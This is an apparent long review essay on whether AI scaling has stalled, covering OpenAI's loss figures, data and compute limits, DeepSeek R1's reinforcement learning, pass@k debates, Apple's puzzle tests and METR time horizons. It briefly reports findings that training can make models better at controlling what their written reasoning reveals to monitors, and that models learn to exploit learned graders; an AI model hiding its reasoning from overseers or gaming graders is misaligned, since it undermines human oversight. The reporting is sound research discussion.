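Eight days before GPT-4.5 came out, Marcus wrote in Fortune that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise that had failed. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, who had described the scaling laws as observations that might not last. His newest example was xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Its answers to Marcus also included an earthquake in Montana that never happened.

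The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more careful case in *AI Scaling Myths* (June 2024), arguing that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They pointed out that scaling laws predict loss and that no law predicts which abilities will follow. They also thought that developers were close to running out of high-quality text and that customers were pushing them towards smaller, cheaper models.

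People who spoke of a wall in this period were usually making one or more of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **The scaling law broke.** To show this, a developer would have to train a large model by the same method as a series of small ones and get a higher loss than the small ones predicted.
- **The gains became too small or too costly.** This can be true while the law holds perfectly, since tenfold compute lowers loss by only about a tenth. The evidence would be tests of ability, set against the price.
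- **The inputs ran short.** This is a question of how much text, how many chips and how much electricity developers can get.

Grok 3's mistakes are evidence only about whether the gains were worth having, because a model can make silly errors and still have exactly the loss that the scaling formula predicted.

### OpenAI's loss figures

For two years, outsiders could only guess about the scaling law itself. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

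OpenAI measured all the models on the same data, taken from its own code and kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these losses are much lower than Chinchilla's. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, which convert to probabilities as follows:

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
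| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the turn to reasoning models. The exception in pretraining was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later.

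Progress in pretraining then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The slower rate amounts to a drop of roughly 0.07 in three years, less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

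Anthropic's curve also falls. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it in reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which suggests that the relationship between the two has not broken down.

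None of this directly tests the scaling law, because the OpenAI chart plots loss against date and the law relates loss to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with loss plotted against training compute. Without it, the best evidence is GPT-4.5, which used far more compute than GPT-4 and had a lower loss. OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had, and the curve flattened. It looks much more likely that OpenAI stopped scaling pretraining than that the scaling law stopped holding.

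The curve's exact shape is less certain. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that packs more characters into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it held out only a small amount of data. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible. Loss on code is also an imperfect measure of progress, because putting more code into the training mix lowers it whether or not the model gets better at anything else.

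### What changed in 2026

The least surprising explanation is that OpenAI caught up on pretraining. Commenting on the METR analysis in *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, when the curve bends, the company had a new base model, code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had a lot of computing power that its earlier pretraining runs had not used. If so, some of the later speed came from a backlog, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has worked through it.

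OpenAI seems to expect otherwise. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. The word "similar" suggests that new methods, as well as larger computers, caused the fall in 2026.

Supporters of scaling usually count new algorithms as part of it. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) describes them as largely "discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers with more compute tend to find more of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives this view some support. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, mostly through many small changes. Such gradual refinements fit easily within the broad reading of scaling.

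One change may be larger. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer. An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once, whereas a looped one passes it through some of them several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Looping changes the network, so a critic could fairly call it a new architecture under the rule of thumb for what counts as a refinement. But it keeps the Transformer's layers and the training task of predicting text, and it is far from the world models LeCun wants. If the report is true, I think it counts against the narrowest version of scaling but does little to support the new-ideas view.

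### Were the gains worth the cost?

For customers in early 2025, GPT-4.5 was mostly not worth its price, because reasoning models solved harder problems for a fraction of the money. But GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as anyone should have expected. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) summarises an analysis that found its benchmark results close to the trend from earlier models, slightly above it on some tests and slightly below on others. People who expected ten times the compute to bring a dramatic change had misunderstood that trend.

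Comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models also understates what pretraining contributes. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. Some of the benefit of a large pretraining run therefore appears only after the next stage of training, which GPT-4.5 had not gone through when it was released.

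Some arguments for diminishing returns depend on the choice of test. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would soon add only one or two percentage points. But models were already scoring nearly 90 percent, so the curve would have flattened as scores approached the maximum of 100, however much the models were improving. The curve also depends on compute estimates for just two anchor models.

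Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers a better measure of how much pretraining matters. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, those with equally good pretraining improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of the overall rate. So roughly half of the progress came from outside pretraining, and the rest accompanied lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the same split holds for the leading companies' models.

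### Running out of text

Estimates from Epoch AI supported Sutskever's worry about data. In 2024 it estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for repeated training on the same text. The true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

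At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens of text would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, more than a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A shortage of text therefore cannot explain why a model with ten times GPT-4's compute disappointed people, unless only a small fraction of that text is good, which is possible. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, notes on a discussion among GPT-4.5's developers, describes data replacing compute as the main constraint.

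Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Developers have models rephrase scarce documents, write explanations and exercises, or record worked solutions. GPT-4.5's training data already included some output from smaller models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

A model trained on an earlier model's output can pick up its mistakes. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare words and facts disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. Later work found that models mostly avoid this collapse if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it.

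Synthetic data has a more basic limit, which is that a model cannot discover a fact about the world by writing about it. Synthetic data adds information only when something outside the model checks it, such as a computer running the code or a proof checker accepting the proof. No such checker exists for history or for advice on a difficult colleague. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the data shortage fairly smoothly by having models generate data through interaction with simulations and the real world. They also say today's methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

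The fall in loss in 2026 shows that a shortage of text had not stopped pretraining by then. OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra trained on, so it is unclear how the company avoided the problem. The test was also on code, which is the easiest kind of text to generate and check in bulk.

### Chips and power

Epoch AI also asked, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. Its middle estimates were:

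| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^29 | Electricity for data centres spread over several regions |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | Capacity to package chips and make fast memory |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 | Text, images and video, including synthetic data |
| Latency | 3 × 10^31 | The minimum time each training step takes |

Latency matters because a network has to finish one training step before it starts the next, and extra chips can shorten a step only so far. All four estimates were very uncertain. Electricity was the tightest limit, but it still allowed a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

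Two years later, supply was growing quickly, but more slowly than in the first boom. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it had grown sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The biggest sites have grown faster than the total. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power.

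Chip supply could limit scaling even while it grows this fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. If developers' total use of compute grows at that rate while supply grows 2.5-fold, their share of the supply rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. At those rates, a 25 percent share would reach 100 percent in about three years, and developers would have to slow down before then. This rough calculation suggests that limits on inputs will start to matter in the late 2020s and were not the reason GPT-4.5 was disappointing.

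### Reasoning without writing it down

In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that as pretraining loss falls, models get better at solving problems immediately, without a chain of thought (written working). Some architecture changes also improve this ability. These findings complicate the view, common by 2025, that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its reasoning from later training.

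Pachocki had described the same thing two months earlier, writing that better pretraining was making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Astra's high scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its reasoning effort set to "none" are also consistent with this.

This is the best evidence for the narrow reading since GPT-4. If learning to predict text better makes models better at reasoning without writing out their steps, then Gwern was at least partly right that the last small reductions in loss would require the most understanding. But this evidence does not prove the narrow reading, because the models people test have usually been trained further after pretraining, and newer models differ from older ones in more than their loss.

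Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Developers rely on this reasoning to see what a model is doing, and Wang and colleagues expect such monitoring to become harder as developers scale models up.

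## Reasoning models and whether they answer the critics

Written reasoning became central to leading AI systems in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o had solved about 12 percent of the problems. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem, and 83 percent when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts per problem.

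OpenAI also published two charts. One showed o1's accuracy rising steadily each time the company multiplied the compute it used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed a similar rise as the model used more inference compute on each problem. Pretraining was improving slowly at the time, so supporters of scaling welcomed two more quantities to scale. OpenAI disclosed very little about the training, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in detail.

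### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a Transformer with 671 billion parameters that the company had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They then repeated four steps:

1. The training program gives the model 32 questions that have checkable answers. The prompt tells it to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
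3. Ordinary software scores every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against test cases. Attempts also earn a reward for following the format, but nobody grades the reasoning.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts become less probable.

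DeepSeek ran this cycle 10,400 times, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. The strength of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes get more weight. But if all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question.

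The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 16 answers brought its score to 86.7 percent. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had rewarded length. It began checking its own work and trying other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly started using "wait" much more often.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and often ignored instructions. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with imitation of good answers. Late in the process, it added rewards from models that predict which answer people would prefer.

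| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 30.3% | 30.1% |

The first round of reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the gain in mathematics. The later stages mostly made the model more helpful and better at code, and did not improve its recall of facts. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt takes too long. Guo and colleagues report that R1 was not much better than the company's ordinary model at software engineering.

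### Scaling or a new method?

R1-Zero is evidence against the narrow reading of "scaling alone", which holds that scaling pretraining is enough. The pretrained model failed most AIME problems until DeepSeek trained it further with reinforcement learning. o3's jump in score on ARC-AGI-1, a month before R1's release, also counts against that reading.

Supporters of the broad reading can plausibly claim the result. The network was still a Transformer, and the reinforcement learning was a simplified version of a 2017 algorithm. OpenAI's charts for o1 also looked like scaling curves, with steady gains each time compute was multiplied. But this training changes how the model learns, so it is more than a better harness. Critics who said in 2020 that predicting text would not be enough were right about that, and some can add that the answer checkers are explicit, rule-following programs. However,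 R1 uses those programs only during training and reasons without them afterward.

Chang treats reasoning models as a position between scaling and world models, and doubts that they change much. Chang argues that a language model does only fast, automatic System 1 thinking, and that reinforcement learning teaches it to simulate deliberation more fluently. As evidence, Chang reports that sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken view) rose with capability across the GPT-5 line and reached 11.4 percent in GPT-5.1. Sycophancy is a real fault, but it is weak evidence that the models do not deliberate, because a person can reason well and still give in under pressure.

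R1 supports the broad reading, but it doesn't settle how far this kind of training can go. If the training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the gains should stop once it has brought them all out.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The best-known evidence that it doesn't comes from Tsinghua University. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem at k if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

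pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will probably appear unable to solve it if tested only once. Over 256 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4 percent.

This can reverse a comparison. For example, a base model might have a 2 percent chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it might have a 90 percent chance of solving seven and no chance of solving the other three.

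| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout their tests in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead. In a training run by the researchers themselves, the score for single attempts rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

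A base model might reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have produced them itself. Distillation, which here means training a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, by contrast raised scores at every number of attempts.

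These results matter less to users than they may seem to, because someone with 256 different answers and no answer key still has to work out which is right. A model that usually succeeds on the first attempt is far more useful. The measure also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a proof given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible in practice. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

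Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tried that almost at once. In *ProRL* (May 2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some kinds of puzzle, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where it had already done well, training still narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

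*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps to explain how both findings can be right. It tracked individual problems through RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method described above). A fair number of problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a benchmark kept out of training. But the model also stopped solving a growing number of others, which hid the gain in the total. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, which had no successes in eight attempts, the score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Training on easier groups could lower it. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training a model on problems it can already solve.

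A proof cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, supports the pessimistic view. It shows that no algorithm of this type can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, as in the case of the 16 failed attempts. But the proof does not rule out a model that improves by solving easier problems and then starts to solve harder ones.

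*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how that can happen. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem less than once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent a step, it will solve the long one about 13 percent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of taste, but it is one for somebody who needs the problem solved.

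Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly active by the end. This group is small, and most of what the training strengthened was already present.

Not all researchers have changed their minds. *AGPO* (2026), which covers work on search advertising at the Chinese retailer JD, still describes reinforcement learning as amplifying correct paths that the base model already has. The review's summary of the field is that the training makes success more reliable on problems well within the base model's range and can produce something new near the edge of that range. This account fits the other results best. It would also explain why reinforcement learning works better on models with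 more pretraining, since more problems then lie near the edge.

### What the gains cost

Even if reinforcement learning adds ability, it may do so inefficiently. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord pointed out that a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate tens of thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimated that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

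A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or roughly two-thirds of a megabyte. DeepSeek had pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. So little feedback seems unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics from scratch, and Guo and colleagues write that the pretrained model already had much of the potential. Its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web.

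Ord's later essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimated how much compute further gains would require. Using OpenAI's charts, he found that reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same improvement, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He combined this with earlier estimates of how inference compares with pretraining and concluded that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

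Developers could at first afford to multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning many times over because they were starting from very little. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase is a major expense. Ord therefore expected progress from scaling to slow, with more of it coming from inference, which users pay for each time they ask a question.

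His estimate relies on a few charts, mostly of scores on one mathematics exam, and it holds the training method fixed, so it offers little evidence about the effect of better algorithms or better practice problems. Progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasters expected, but that does not refute him, because pretraining also sped up that year and outsiders can't separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning. His argument counts against the expectation that reinforcement learning alone will make the broad reading true.

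### Apple's arithmetic and puzzle tests

Other critics doubt that the models reason at all, whatever their scores. A group at Apple has produced the most widely discussed evidence. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K questions into templates so they could change the names and numbers without changing the logic. The models' scores varied from one version to the next and were usually lower than on the original questions.

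GSM-Symbolic tested models on math word problems with an added sentence that looked relevant but wasn't. One question asked how many kiwis a man had picked over three days, and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. The added sentences lowered scores by up to 65 percent. o1-preview did much better than most, but its score still fell by about 17 percent.

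Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, moved on to puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap red and blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor near someone else's agent unless their own is present.
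- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and had software check every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On hard puzzles, both scored close to zero.

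The Apple team's results on medium-difficulty puzzles also bear on Yue and colleagues' claim. The team gave ordinary and reasoning models the same total number of tokens, so an ordinary model could make many short attempts while a reasoning model made a few long ones. The two performed about equally on MATH-500, as in the Tsinghua results, but on the medium puzzles the ordinary models did not catch up even with extra attempts.

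As puzzles got harder, the reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought up to a point, then wrote shorter ones, even though they were well below their output limit. When the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that the model only had to follow it, performance still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without it.

Gary Marcus called the paper a possible "knockout blow" and noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957.

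### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics soon replied that the paper had measured how much the models could write, not how well they could reason. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimated that writing down each move takes 10 tokens. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens.

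| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 15 disks, the full answer is five times longer than the models could write, so a score of zero is meaningless. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints that answer, and nearly all of the programs worked, though there were few trials.

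Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The paper used a three-person boat with six or more pairs of actors and agents, and a boat that size can't get that many pairs across. The Apple team counted these cases as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result still holds because the models start failing at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes less than a twentieth of the space available. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, quoting one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early cannot explain wrong moves. With ten disks, the models typically made an illegal move within the first hundred moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 trips.

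The Apple team also rejects the test in which models write a program, because code for the Tower of Hanoi is all over the web and a model can reproduce it without working anything out. They compare this to a student in a calculus exam pointing out that software could do the integral. The objection is fair if the aim is to test unaided reasoning, but it is less persuasive for judging whether an AI system can do a job, since people use software at work too.

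### Small errors over many moves

Accuracy fell faster than it would have if the models knew what to do but had the same small chance of slipping on every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95 percent accuracy and errors were independent, it should still have solved the eight-disk puzzle about two times in three.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that the errors are not independent. At each step the network has to pick out a few relevant tokens and ignore the rest, and it does this slightly imprecisely. The imprecision builds up as the text gets longer and causes a wrong token once it crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to

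accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Starting both explanations at 95 percent for five disks gives:

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 18% | 0.3% |

The last column closely resembles the collapse that the Apple team reported, even though the network in this account follows the right method throughout. This account is only an illustration, since the starting value and q = 2 are convenient assumptions.

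Raju and Netrapalli, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, tested the full formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorised answer would not help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. The formula failed completely for one model on ordinary addition, apparently because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers made it follow one method, the formula fitted again.

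They could also reduce the errors by labelling every digit in a multiplication with its place, which made the weaker Gemini model more accurate than the stronger one was with an ordinary prompt. This suggests that the errors came from losing track of the digits' positions, since labels would be unlikely to fix an inability to reason.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a more drastic remedy. Its software splits a 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 single moves and gives the model each one separately. For every move, it collects answers until one leads the others by a set number of votes, and it discards responses that show signs of a problem. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The model could evidently make any individual move, and the software supplied the reliability it lacked over long sequences.

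Accumulated errors do not explain all of the Apple paper's results. The formula covers repetitive tasks with a known method, but an 11-trip river crossing is short and requires a search for a safe order instead of repetition. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models did badly because larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models were relying on familiar solutions, much as Chollet had said they do.

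### Puzzles in 2026

Newer models still have the problem. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, river crossings, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy dropped abruptly as the puzzles got larger, often by more than half. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and doing well on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

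Utsho and colleagues take the abruptness as a sign of shallow pattern matching, because they would expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. That inference is doubtful, since their own paper notes that small errors compound over a long solution and can cause a sharp collapse. A careful person who understood the rule would probably still make a mistake when copying out 4,000 moves by hand. Utsho and colleagues also allowed no tools and counted any formatting mistake as a failure.

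The models they tested are about a year older than the best ones of December 2026. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that newer systems can plan through unfamiliar puzzles, at least when they see the result of each move. It doesn't show that Astra can write out a whole solution without feedback, which is a different skill.

### Which criticisms still stand

The broadest criticism, that language models repeat familiar solutions and cannot work through a hard new problem, is no longer tenable, because reasoning models contributed to new research-level proofs in 2026. The strongest interpretation of Yue and colleagues' result is also no longer tenable, because researchers have since trained models to solve problems that the base models missed in every attempt. The result still supports the narrower claims that reinforcement learning needs some successes to work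 with and that careless training can narrow what a model can do.

The Apple team was right that reasoning models are unreliable at carrying out long procedures unaided. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A model that writes a short program to move the disks has done the task by Burnell and colleagues' standard, but Hendrycks and colleagues would want to know whether it could do the task without the program. This weakness is not a major obstacle under the broad reading of scaling, which allows tools.

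The strongest criticism is that reasoning learned in training may not carry over to other problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy for one kind of problem, then fall back on a brittle substitute when problems become harder or less familiar. Neither of the usual explanations, an incapable base model or cheating during training, applies here.

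Developers can respond by training on more kinds of problem, but only where they can check the answers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade R1's reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit such graders. For the same reason, it limited training on predicted human preferences to the final 400 steps. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a reliable checker can score. They describe scaling up reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem for tasks that have no such checker, such as writing.

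## Long tasks and paid work

Much paid work is as hard to check automatically as writing, so it is a good test of whether the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to useful jobs. It also matters because OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. By late 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a week, but when Epoch AI gave leading models its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee.

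### The time horizon

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do each task and times them. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the professionals have about five years' experience on average. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful attempts.
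2. The model attempts each task six times, using tools. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

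A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

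### Extrapolating the trend

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of 50 minutes, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months. To see when it would reach a month of human work, or 167 working hours, divide by 50 minutes and count the doublings:

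log₂(167 hours ÷ 50 minutes) = log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 doublings

7.6 doublings × 7 months ≈ 54 months

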